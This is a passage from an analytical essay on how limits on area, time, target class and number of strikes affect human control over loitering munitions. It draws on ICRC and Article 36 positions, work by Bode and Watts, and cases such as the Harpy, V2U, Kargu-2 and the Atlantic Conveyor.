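Real errors are presumably a mixture. If half of the 2% came from objects that the software always misreads and half from random error on each look, the 50-square-kilometre box would bring the chance down from 45% to about 30%. Testers could measure the proportions by flying a seeker past the same tractor many times, but not by averaging the error rate over many different tractors. A commander needs to know the proportions to judge how much the box reduces the risk.

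Lookalikes also move. If a road through the small box brings ten more lorries past during the two hours and the munition looks at each of them, it encounters 15 lookalikes instead of five. The chance of a false strike is then 26%, even if every error is of the once-and-for-all kind. So when there is traffic, a longer search raises the risk under both assumptions about error.

The emptier place in the last row reduces wrongful strikes as much as the much smaller box does in the best case, whichever kind of error is involved. Much of the value of an area limit therefore depends on where the commander puts the box. The same reasoning applies to a mine, which stays still while the lookalikes come to it, so what matters is how many pass over it before it stops working. A Russian working paper from 2003, quoted by Article 36, put the chance that a modern anti-vehicle fuze classifies its target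 correctly at above 95%. If that left 5% of civilian vehicles misread, and 60 of them drove over such a mine, the chance that at least one would set it off would be about 95%.

The law sets no percentage at which such a flight becomes unlawful. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that it could, at least for proportionality, because expected civilian harm and military advantage are both hard to quantify, and weighing them against each other takes human judgement. A commander can use the arithmetic to work out which of two plans is safer, but still has to decide whether the safer one is acceptable.

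### How a commander's knowledge ages

The formula covers only strikes on the wrong object. A strike on a real tank can also be wrongful, for instance if a family has stopped their car beside it since the commander last looked.

Suppose that something invalidates one of the commander's assumptions about the box once every six hours on average, at random moments. The chance that they all still hold after t hours is then e^(−t/6), which is 92% after half an hour, 72% after two hours and 37% after six. This curve shows how long the commander can keep relying on his judgement. The six-hour average is invented, like the other figures. It might be ten minutes on a road full of refugees, or days on a closed stretch of open sea. A failed assumption also does not make every strike wrongful, since most tanks will not be near the place where something changed.

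Target information starts to go out of date when someone last observes the area, which may be well before launch. If the photographs are two hours old when the munition takes off, the chance that they are still valid at the end of a two-hour flight is 51%. If they are from the previous day, a half-hour flight is hardly better than a long one, because the chance has already fallen to about 2%. Article 36 therefore proposes a duty, separate from any limit on the length of the weapon's search, to make the legal judgement close enough in time to that search. A commander could meet this duty by setting an expiry time on the launch order.

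Assumptions about a smaller box stay valid for longer, even when the smaller size does not reduce false matches. If changes are spread evenly over the 400 square kilometres, a 50-square-kilometre box has an eighth as many, or one every 48 hours on average. The chance that the assumptions about it still hold is 96% after two hours, compared with 72% for the large box, and 88% after six hours, compared with 37%.

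Under supervision, a commander's information can be only minutes old, provided a reconnaissance drone is sending back fresh pictures of the permitted area and the operator can still call the munition off. If the link fails, that information becomes steadily more out of date. This is the most practical reason for combining supervision with a time limit, which the commander can set to the longest period for which he would be content to rely on the last good picture.

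When Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac surveyed governments' positions, governments had not set any of these limits in hours. The prevailing view was that the more changeable the surroundings and the more civilians present, the closer in time the judgement must be to the use of force. Some states and experts went further and read the duty of "constant care" for civilians as an indirect requirement to supervise the weapon throughout. Others replied that the law requires only what is feasible, and that a strict duty to be able to call off an attack could outlaw ordinary missiles that cannot be recalled after launch.

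### What a cap on engagements adds

The expected 0.6 false strikes is for a weapon that can strike repeatedly, which would make two or more false strikes on 12% of these flights. An expendable munition can strike only once, so its expected number of false strikes is 0.45.

That saving is modest because the example is fairly benign. If the commander has misjudged the place, and it is harvest time with ten times as many tractors as he thought, a weapon without a cap would make about six false strikes on average, while the expendable munition would almost certainly make one. The cap is the only limit in the example that works however wrong the estimates of lookalikes and error rates are. The value of the area limit, by contrast, depends on how well the commander knows the ground and how the software fails.

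The effect of the cap also depends on the number of real targets. If there are tanks in the box, and the munition would recognise 2.4 of them on average over a full flight, compared with 0.6 false matches, then four matches in five are genuine. Because the munition strikes only the first match, the chance that it hits a tractor is 19%, compared with 45% when there are no tanks. Article 36 also notes that, for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Good evidence that targets are present therefore protects civilians too, and searching an area in the hope of finding a target is a bad use of such a weapon.

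Article 36 would require the commander to set or control the number of strikes in each attack. It did not propose a maximum because it thought any figure would probably be arbitrary across such different weapons. It also counts the size of the explosion as part of the quantity of force. A warhead that scatters fragments over a wide area makes each mistake worse and gives the commander more ground to check around every possible point of impact.

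### Which assumptions carry the result

These calculations all assume that the 2% false-match rate is known. To be fairly sure that the true rate is no higher, testers would have to show the seeker about 150 different lookalikes, under the conditions in which the army will use it, without a single false match. If the rate is actually 10%, perhaps because of mist or because farmers have thrown tarpaulins over their machines, the chance of a false strike is 95% in the original two-hour flight and 39% even in the best case for the small box.

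The number of lookalikes is no easier to estimate. The commander can estimate it only if he knows what the weapon could mistake for a target, and he may not know this if the target profile is machine-learned. An enemy who knows the profile can also change both numbers.

The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose the 2% is an average over 100 days, and the software makes no mistakes on 98 of them but misreads every lookalike on the other two because of a flaw that appears only in low winter sun. The expected number of false strikes is still 0.6 per flight, but the chance of at least one falls from 45% to 2%. On a day when the flaw appears, a weapon without a cap would attack about 30 tractors. The small box would hardly change the chance of such a day, but it would reduce the number of tractors attacked to five, and a cap of one attack would reduce it to one.

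Launching several munitions raises the same problem. If a dozen each fly the original mission and their errors are independent, at least one false strike is practically certain. But if all twelve run the same software over the same ground and misread the same objects every time, the chance of at least one false strike stays at 45%. When one of them mistakes an excavator for a tank, the other eleven will make the same mistake if they reach it, so sending more munitions gives the commander no independent check on the target.

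## How are loitering munitions limited in practice?

Those calculations assumed a hypothetical tank-hunting munition whose commander set every limit before launch. Operators of real loitering munitions more often choose a target on video during the flight and leave software to finish the attack. Manufacturers and journalists call both arrangements "autonomous", although they give people very different kinds of control.

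### Locking on and searching

With a target lock, an operator marks a vehicle on the video. Software then keeps that vehicle in the camera's view and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails on the way down. With an area search, someone loads a target profile and a boundary beforehand, and the munition strikes whatever it finds inside the boundary that fits the profile, without anyone marking individual targets.

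With a target lock, a person chooses the object and in effect approves the strike, and the machine carries out only the last few seconds. A lock therefore falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Its limits are narrow by default, because the drone acts alone for a few seconds, over a few hundred metres, against one object. In an area search, the commander has to set all of those limits.

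A drone tracking a marked target may briefly have to search for it, though over a tiny area. If smoke hides a marked lorry and the software has to find it again, it may select the lorry parked alongside instead.

Many advertisements for "autonomous" drones refer only to a third ability, flying a route without a pilot. This ability has little bearing on who chooses the target.

### Harpy and Harop

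The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is the nearest real equivalent to the munition in the radar box. According to Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the crew enters two things before launch: a route or satellite coordinates to set where the Harpy will circle, and the radar frequencies it should look for. After launch it needs no human input, and if an attack is broken off, it goes back to circling.

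IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY NG* (2025), calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". According to Bode and Watts, IAI also advertises a flight time of nine hours and a communication range of 200 kilometres. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a product page from IAI's partner Palladyne AI, gives the same flight time and claims that the weapon works where satellite navigation does not.

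These figures come from the sellers, and nine hours is only how long the aircraft can stay up. At the made-up rate of change used in the last section, there would be a 22% chance that all of a commander's assumptions still held after nine hours.

It is less clear whether a person can call a Harpy off. IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s so that crews could designate targets remotely, but the Harpy has no camera, so the crew cannot see what is next to the radar. A Harpy that detects no radar keeps circling. Unless it destroys or disarms itself before its fuel runs out, it comes down with a live warhead and endangers the people below.

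The Harop, IAI's later design, carries a camera. Its crew programs it before launch to fly to a "Holding Area" and circle there. An operator then directs it to the target area, selects a target on the video and orders the attack. If the operator sees nothing worth striking, the Harop does not attack. Bode and Watts count four points at which people can control the munition: they choose the area, can move the munition during the flight, inspect the target, and can abort the dive and attack again with the same munition. IAI again claims a flight time of nine hours and a range of 200 kilometres.

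This is IAI's account of how people use the weapon. In April 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop against a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers, and a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said seven died. Bode and Watts suspect this was the first combat use of any loitering munition, but they could not tell how much control the operator had over the strike. They also see possible signs that the Harop could attack without a person assessing the target.

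IAI now sells a smaller weapon, the Mini Harpy, which has both a camera and a radar seeker. IAI offers it with a human in the loop or with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option", and claims at least 80 minutes of endurance and a range of 100 kilometres. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types".

A Harpy's seeker limits it to targets that emit radar signals, whatever its crew does. Because a Mini Harpy's camera does not impose this limit, its target class depends on which profile the user loads and which mode the user selects. An outsider cannot determine either by inspecting the weapon.

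### Lancet and V2U

Russia's Lancet-3, made by ZALA Aero, has a published range of 40 kilometres and an endurance of 40 minutes. Russian forces have used it against trucks, tanks, howitzers and air-defence systems, most of them stationary.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Lancet attack. A reconnaissance drone finds the target and sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its coordinates and some images to the Lancet. One Lancet operator said in an interview that for the final approach he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". Ira locks onto the target the crew selected, and the Lancet does not search for targets itself.

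ZALA Aero has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked like a person was steering, so the hits may not be evidence of more advanced autonomy.

The V2U is the better candidate for a weapon that searches. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) combines details published in June 2025 by Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) with the account of Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examined drones recovered after attacks. Russian forces first used the V2U in February 2025, in the Sumy region, and by mid-May Beskrestnov estimated that they were using 30 to 50 a day. He estimated its range at 40 to 60 kilometres on one occasion and 80 on another. The drone carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead, a good camera, an Nvidia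 computing module and a drive that apparently stores pictures of the terrain. HUR said that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

Much less is known about the V2U's limits. Specialists could list its parts, but the defence analyst Cranny-Evans (2025), in *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, pointed out that it was unclear what its developers had trained it to engage. Its stored pictures limit where it can navigate by camera, but they don't show where its crew has permitted it to strike.

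### Ukrainian drones with a target lock

Many Ukrainian strike drones have a target lock, including the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy. Its operator controls it through a Starlink satellite terminal, and in steep dives or sharp turns the antenna can lose the satellite, often when the operator most needs the picture. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, described how operators use the lock to Business Insider in August 2026. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays the interview. The operator identifies the target, selects it and marks it for the guidance system, which tracks it through the last seconds of flight if the signal disappears.

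Other Ukrainian companies sell the same ability. F-Drones builds it into a drone called LITAVR, and The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1, a module that users can fit to different drone models.

The table compares the five weapons. The figures for the Israeli weapons are manufacturers' claims, the Lancet's probably are too, and the V2U's are Ukrainian estimates.

| | Harpy | Harop | Lancet-3 | V2U | Hornet |
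|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Radar signals in chosen frequency bands | Whatever the operator selects on video | Whatever the crew selects, mostly military vehicles and equipment | Unknown | Whatever the operator marks |
| Endurance or range | 9 hours | 9 hours | 40 minutes | 40 to 80 km | Acts alone for the last seconds |
| Search area | Loitering area | Holding area, which the operator can change | None of its own | Unknown | None of its own |
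| Who sets the limits, and when | Crew, before launch | Crew before launch, operator in flight | Crew, before launch or before the final approach | Unknown | Operator, in flight |
| Can a person call it off? | Uncertain; it breaks off if the radar goes silent | Yes | Presumably, while the link holds | Only if it has a working link | Presumably, while the link holds |
| If it finds nothing | Keeps circling until its fuel runs out | Waits for the operator to choose | Crew has to find another target | Unknown | Operator marks nothing, so no strike |

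Only the Harpy, and probably the V2U, rely on operating limits instead of having a person choose the target. Outsiders know roughly what a Harpy crew enters before launch, but almost nothing about what a V2U crew enters.

### What Bode and Watts found

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study military autonomy at the University of Southern Denmark and Royal Holloway, University of London, catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. Three are mainly for attacking radars, and about half are mainly for attacking people and unarmoured vehicles. The catalogue includes well-known weapons from recent wars and a few that never entered service. Bode and Watts also wrote case studies of Libya, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

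They worked entirely from open sources, mainly manufacturers' brochures and defence ministries' publications, but also trade press, other catalogues and social media. They recorded each weapon's range, endurance, sensors and targets, what it does automatically, and what its operator does.

All 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied appear to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly can abort a strike. At least eight seem to have software that recognises targets or other objects, though Bode and Watts could not verify this. They conclude that direct human control over each target is a widely accepted principle, but that many of the weapons have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without it.

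They also describe how manufacturers have moved since the early 2010s from large weapons that hunted radars towards small ones that infantry can carry, often for use against people and in towns. Fourteen of the 24 weapons can carry a fragmentation warhead. The target classes have therefore widened to include people, while the weapons have moved into places with many civilians.

Bode and Watts acknowledge that their method has limits. A manufacturer may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to the United Nations, and brochures don't include the rules under which an army uses the weapon. The Russian KUB-BLA, for example, is hard to classify. Its manufacturer says it strikes either at coordinates that someone enters or on the basis of an image. It may search for a match to a stored image, but Bode and Watts could not tell whether an operator would then check the match.

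They have good evidence of what manufacturers have built and how manufacturers describe it. They have weaker evidence for their larger claim that these weapons have already reduced people's control over individual strikes, because that depends on what operators do. They want governments to keep real-time human assessment of each target and also to limit how long such weapons operate, over what area and in what surroundings. They would bar those that work as autonomous weapons from populated areas.

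### What the UN experts established about the Kargu-2

The most famous supposed case of a weapon choosing its own human targets comes from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier between forces allied to the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord and those allied to the commander Khalifa Haftar. One paragraph of the report, which is more than 500 pages long, mentions the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that weighs 7 kilograms and has an advertised range of 10 kilometres and endurance of half an hour.

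*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an entry in the ICRC's legal casebook, reproduces the passage. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

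The Panel asserted that someone had deployed weapons that could attack without a link to an operator. It did not state whether a Kargu-2 was in its autonomous mode during any particular attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the Panel also did not say for certain that one had killed anybody. The Panel reported significant casualties among Haftar's allies but attributed them to harassment by armed drones and autonomous weapons together.

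Hakan Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator pushing the button. But in 2018 STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes", and it dropped such language after the UN report. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its wording and not the technology, which seems the most natural reading. STM's denial is therefore weak evidence, though this does not make the Panel's claim strong.

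STM's old advertising also offered "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A drone that flies to coordinates or follows a locked target can attack without a data link, so a missing link does not prove that the drone searched an area, although "find" suggests it did. The Libyan case therefore shows very little about control, because nobody has publicly established what area, time or target class the operators set, if they set any.

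### How jamming moves the decision earlier

A person who approves each strike needs one radio channel to receive video and another to send commands. Both sides in Ukraine jam these channels and satellite navigation. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, HUR (also spelled GUR) found only one GPS module in the V2U and took this as a sign that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming.

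A target lock helps only if the link lasts until the operator has marked a target. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its operator can recognise and mark a lorry from 500 metres. The link then has to last until 18 seconds before impact. If a jammer cuts it at 2 kilometres, 72 seconds before impact, the operator loses the picture before he can mark the lorry and cannot use the lock.

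If the lorry is parked, the drone can fly to where a scout last saw it. But a lorry driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be a kilometre away by the time the drone arrives, so the drone might have to search about 3 square kilometres. If the drone lost contact ten minutes before arriving, the lorry could be anywhere within about 8 kilometres of its last known position, an area of nearly 220 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the time out of contact, and if lookalikes are evenly spread, so does the number of things the drone could mistake for the lorry.

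As jamming reaches further from the target, the last decision a person can make becomes less specific. With a good link, an operator approves a particular lorry at the moment of impact, and with a lock he approves it a few seconds earlier. Without a link near the target, he can approve only a place, or a type of vehicle within an area. The commander of the radar box is limited in this way from launch.

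An army facing jamming can still approve each strike if it uses a link that is harder to jam. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break. The Hornet's Starlink terminal has the weakness that Zhluktenko described. An army can also decide not to strike what it cannot see, but people under fire usually find that the least attractive option.

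One compromise is to let the operator choose the search area late in the flight. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 described how the operator first guides the drone to the target's area, and if the link then fails, the drone finds and identifies the target by itself. The drone still searches an area, but the operator has seen it minutes before. The same expert was wary of letting a drone fly 200 kilometres alone, since an error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

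### How much searching without approval has anyone documented?

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns target locks. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. A year later Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported for a Norwegian engineering magazine that operators still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. In August 2026 Zhluktenko said all the systems then in the field kept humans significantly involved, especially in choosing targets.

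He speaks for one side, and some Ukrainian practice may go further than he acknowledged. Expert comments that UNN published a few weeks later describe AI taking part in target selection and recognition in long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, when distance or speed keeps the operator from fully controlling the attack. It is unclear from the comments whether the software proposes targets for a person to confirm or picks them itself.

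The strongest claim about searching concerns the V2U. CSIS judges that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". CSIS relies on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us, which reportedly lacked the components an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to run AI software. It also cites their behaviour, including selecting targets independently and using coloured markings to coordinate in groups.

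In June 2025, HUR described a somewhat different design, with a router and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider that let an operator take manual control through the mobile network. Russia seems to have altered the design over time, so both descriptions may be accurate for different batches. If so, the later drones are the better evidence, because they have no link through which an operator could approve a target in flight.

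But the lack of a control link doesn't show how a drone got its target. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a July 2026 report by Beskrestnov on a Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, that had hit a Ukrainian facility. The drone had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, which Beskrestnov took as a sign that navigation, target acquisition and attack would all become autonomous. A facility stays in one place, though, so its coordinates or picture could have been in the drone's memory at launch. In that case a person chose the target, even if nobody steered the drone.

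Better evidence of a search would be a strike on something whose position nobody could have known at launch. Beskrestnov described one in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly attacked parked vehicles and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal article, cautioned that this assumes the drones chose the targets themselves.

Beskrestnov and HUR both work for a country at war with Russia and may be inclined to stress the threat, but they have the wreckage, which most other commentators don't. The evidence makes it probable that Russia has used a weapon that searches without approval. It does not show how often, or what its operators set it to look for. HUR could identify the make of the router and the size of the drive, but investigators would have to recover the mission settings to learn whether anyone had set a boundary or a time limit.

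## When do limits on a weapon fail to give control?

Even if investigators recovered a V2U and found that its settings specified a small search area, a short time limit and a narrow target class, they could not conclude that its crew had controlled what it hit. Limits can fail in four ways. The target profile may not match what the law allows people to attack. Conditions in the permitted area may change after launch. The mechanism that enforces a limit may stop working. And armies may widen the limits, or launch so many weapons that the small risks from each add up.

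Some of these failures come from the idea of limits itself, and would remain even if every commander took care and every part worked. The rest are failures of execution, which better planning, testing or discipline could reduce. Defenders of limits can answer a failure of execution by proposing a tighter limit. Tightening a limit to address a flaw in the idea usually means giving up some targets or some of the weapon's freedom to search.

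### Objects that are military only for a while

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to move soldiers but that returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

The law treats an object as a military objective only while it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A city bus meets both conditions with soldiers on board and neither once it is back on its usual route, but it looks the same to a camera on both days. Even a weapon with a perfect image recogniser would strike it on the wrong day, so the fault lies in defining targets by their appearance.

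The ICRC would exclude the bus by restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, because the legal status of such objects is unlikely to change between activation and strike, and because they are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that detects the signature of a particular military submarine, but a weapon that detects army utility trucks could easily strike civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape. Attacking an object because of its future purpose is harder still, because the attacker has to work out what the enemy intends to do with it.

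A short time limit does not make up for a broad target class. If scouts see soldiers boarding a bus, the commander could allow strikes on buses in that street for the next ten minutes, but the order would also cover every other bus there. If the scouts can point out the right bus, an operator can mark it, and nobody needs a weapon that searches. Nor is a search needed for a hotel full of troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, because these stay where they are and a person can choose them individually. A search is most useful against civilian vehicles in military service, and their status changes fastest. The ICRC's restriction is therefore reasonable, although governments have since dropped it from the UN text.

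Limiting a weapon to one class of target, such as tanks, does not remove the problem completely. A wrecked tank still looks like a tank, and destroying it may bring no military advantage while endangering anyone stripping it for scrap.

### A radar on the wrong side

An air-defence radar is military by nature, but its signal does not necessarily show which side it belongs to. On 24 March 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88, a missile that homes in on radar emissions, and it damaged the battery's radar. According to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, US Central Command reported no casualties and said that "all parties involved executed according to their training".

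The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the incident as an attack on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of testing, said the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi and had done the right thing (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). The day before, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members.

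The pilot decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack. But a munition programmed to strike any transmitting air-defence radar in the area could have attacked the Patriot for the same reason, and limiting the target class to military objectives by nature would not have prevented it. A library of hostile radar signatures helps when the two sides use different radars, but it helps less in a war like the one in Ukraine, where both armies have operated the Soviet-designed S-300.

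A commander who knows where his own batteries are can tighten the limit on area to exclude them, so failing to do so is an error of execution. That error is not always easy to fix. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, sometimes with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters. If headquarters does not know where a battery is, the officer who sets the area is unlikely to know either.

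### People as a target class

The ICRC argues that in practice nobody could lawfully set an autonomous weapon to target people. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations.

Attackers must spare civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Whether a civilian is doing so can depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a military base loses his protection during the theft if he means to help the other side, but not if he means to sell them for his own profit. Attackers must also spare soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering, and a soldier who was a lawful target can become protected within seconds.

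States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down his rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings. Article 36 adds that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a lawful target, whatever the sensors also recorded about clothing, gestures, height or location.

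Tighter limits on time and area do little to protect soldiers who surrender or are wounded after the weapon is activated. A time limit short enough to rule out a surrender would last only a few seconds, and a person could then just as well choose the individual target. A fence can keep civilians out of an area, but a soldier wounded inside it still fits the target profile.

A weapon that looks for the shape of a human body would keep selecting people after they had surrendered, because they would still have that shape. The ICRC warns that large numbers of such weapons could repeatedly strike soldiers who were already out of the fight. Using them could then violate the ban on "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. The law allows artillery even though shells do not recognise surrender either. The difference is that a gunner fires at a place because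 someone believes that enemy troops are there and still fighting, and an observer who sees raised hands can call off the next salvo.

The objection is stronger if someone watches the area and can stop the weapon, but then the supervisor provides the protection and the limits on time and place add little. For unsupervised weapons, the idea of control through limits is itself flawed, and the only effective way to tighten the target class is to exclude people from it.

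Weapons limited to objects can still kill people in or near them, as Article 36 notes. A tank is a military objective by nature, but its crew may climb out with their hands up while the munition is diving. Tank crews try to surrender less often than infantry come under fire, so limiting weapons to objects reduces the surrender problem but does not solve it.

### When the enemy changes the scene

In 1982, the British government used the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* to carry aircraft and stores to the Falklands War. On 25 May, Argentine pilots fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at the British carrier group. An Exocet flies most of the way without outside guidance, then switches on its own radar to find a ship.

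A year later, Peter Blaker, a defence minister, told the British Parliament in a written answer that the ships had taken the usual precautions, including firing chaff, which creates false radar echoes (Hansard, 1983). He said the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area. *Atlantic Conveyor*, a self-published history, reports that twelve of the ship's crew died, including her captain, and that ten of the twelve helicopters on board were lost.

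The strike on the *Atlantic Conveyor* was probably lawful. Besides the helicopters, she carried 600 cluster bombs, anti-tank missiles, grenades and ammunition, according to the British defence site Think Defence, so she was a military objective by use. But the missiles selected her by her large radar echo, not her cargo, and an empty container ship would have produced much the same echo. Her case resembles that of the bus, except that the missiles hit her while she was still in military service.

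The pilots presumably assumed that missiles sent towards the carriers would find a carrier or at least a warship. That assumption failed within minutes, partly because the British acted to make it fail. A commander can estimate how often traffic or weather changes, but those estimates do not cover an opponent who deliberately changes the scene as soon as he detects the attack. The ICRC therefore expects users to understand how a weapon's sensors respond to deception and countermeasures before they launch it.

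A smaller search area might have excluded a ship at the edge, but the missile would also have missed more often, because warships move while it is in flight. A defender of limits could add that the Argentine commanders would have been content with the result, since a supply ship sailing with a carrier group is a valuable target. The commanders had control in the sense that they could lawfully order the strike and would answer for it, but they had much less control over which ship the missiles hit.

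Limits set before launch can fail when circumstances change afterward, because a commander who decides everything beforehand cannot respond to what he learns later. A smaller area and a shorter flight reduce this problem by leaving less room for change, but they do not remove it. The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A working recall link lets the commander act on some of what he learns after launch.

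### When the limit itself stops working

A software boundary works only if the weapon can determine its own position. A recall order needs a radio link, and a time limit needs a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. Any of these can fail, as self-destruct timers did on the duds in Kuwait. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because the enemy tries to interfere with them.

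Limits on a weapon can also fail from a common cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the recall link fails on one flight in ten and the area boundary on one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a thousand. But if whatever disables the boundary always disables the link as well, both fail on one flight in a hundred, ten times as often. A commander who counts the two as separate safeguards will overestimate the protection they give.

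If the principle behind the 1907 rules on mines and torpedoes were applied to drones, a drone would not be allowed to strike unless it could confirm that it was inside its permitted area and time. Armies have a reason to resist this, because an enemy could then protect targets by disrupting the drone's navigation. How a designer resolves this conflict probably affects civilians more than the size of the permitted area does.

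The ICRC does not accept that fitting a weapon with self-destruct and back-up mechanisms satisfies the duty to take precautions. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets someone intervene before the strike, the law may require it to use that one instead.

Failures of this sort are faults of execution, and testing and redundancy can make them rarer. But a boundary guarantees little even if nothing in the software goes wrong, as a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 illustrates. According to a *New York Times* investigation relayed in the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, with no radio link back. One drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone went wide and hit a block of flats instead, and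 the blast killed three people who had taken shelter there.

The boundary limited where the software could choose a target, but the warhead went off somewhere else. Whatever caused the miss, nobody could call the drone back. A commander therefore has to allow for how far the weapon can miss as well as the size of its warhead. The 14-kilometre flight would have taken only minutes, so a tighter time limit would have made little difference. A limit on the situation of use that ruled out targets beside homes would have prevented the deaths.

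Reports differ on how much of the attack the drone's software controlled. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as guided entirely by an experimental AI system. According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), people chose the petrol station as the target area and the software chose only the final aim point. The two accounts are compatible, because a person selected the place, as with a traditional bomb, and the software selected an object there.

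The second half of the claim has better evidence than earlier claims about Russian drones, which relied on missing antennas. According to the Hindustan Times, the computer module was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code specifying what the drone had been trained to attack. Because the specialists work for one side in the war, outsiders would have to examine the code to confirm their findings.

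Operators who choose to target a petrol station next to flats may not care much who lives there. Limits help operators who want to avoid hitting civilians, but they do not make indifferent operators careful.

### Zones that someone has declared empty

Keeping civilians out of an area is among the strongest limits, provided that they are actually out. The 1996 mine rules require fences, guards and clearance for this reason. Announcing that everyone should have left is much easier, but it does not ensure that they have.

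Russian Telegram channels announced a "red zone" in Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the Dnipro River, where drones would attack. One post, quoted in JURIST's *UN investigators*, warned that "by definition, any movement is a target". In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that drone operators had attacked civilians there for over ten months and could clearly see their targets in the video footage (ReliefWeb). The commission concluded that the attacks were war crimes and part of a planned, systematic campaign. By September, it had found the same pattern in localities along more than 300 kilometres of the river's right bank (UN, 2025).

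People piloted these drones, so the attacks don't show how autonomous weapons behave, but they do show how an army can use a declared zone to excuse an attack. It could launch a weapon that strikes anything that moves, limit it to the red zone for an hour, and claim that the weapon's target profile was accurate because no civilians were supposed to be there. But civilians who ignore a warning are still civilians, and the Kyiv Independent reports that many people still live in the zone. Leaving can be dangerous too. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) reports that drones have made evacuations, among other movements, increasingly deadly.

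Article 36 warned in 2019 that if armies clear an area for autonomous weapons, anyone found inside it may have to show that he is not a target. The law requires the attacker to establish that he is one. The risk exists whether armies clear the area through an honest evacuation or a threat on Telegram, because some people are always too old, ill or stubborn to leave.

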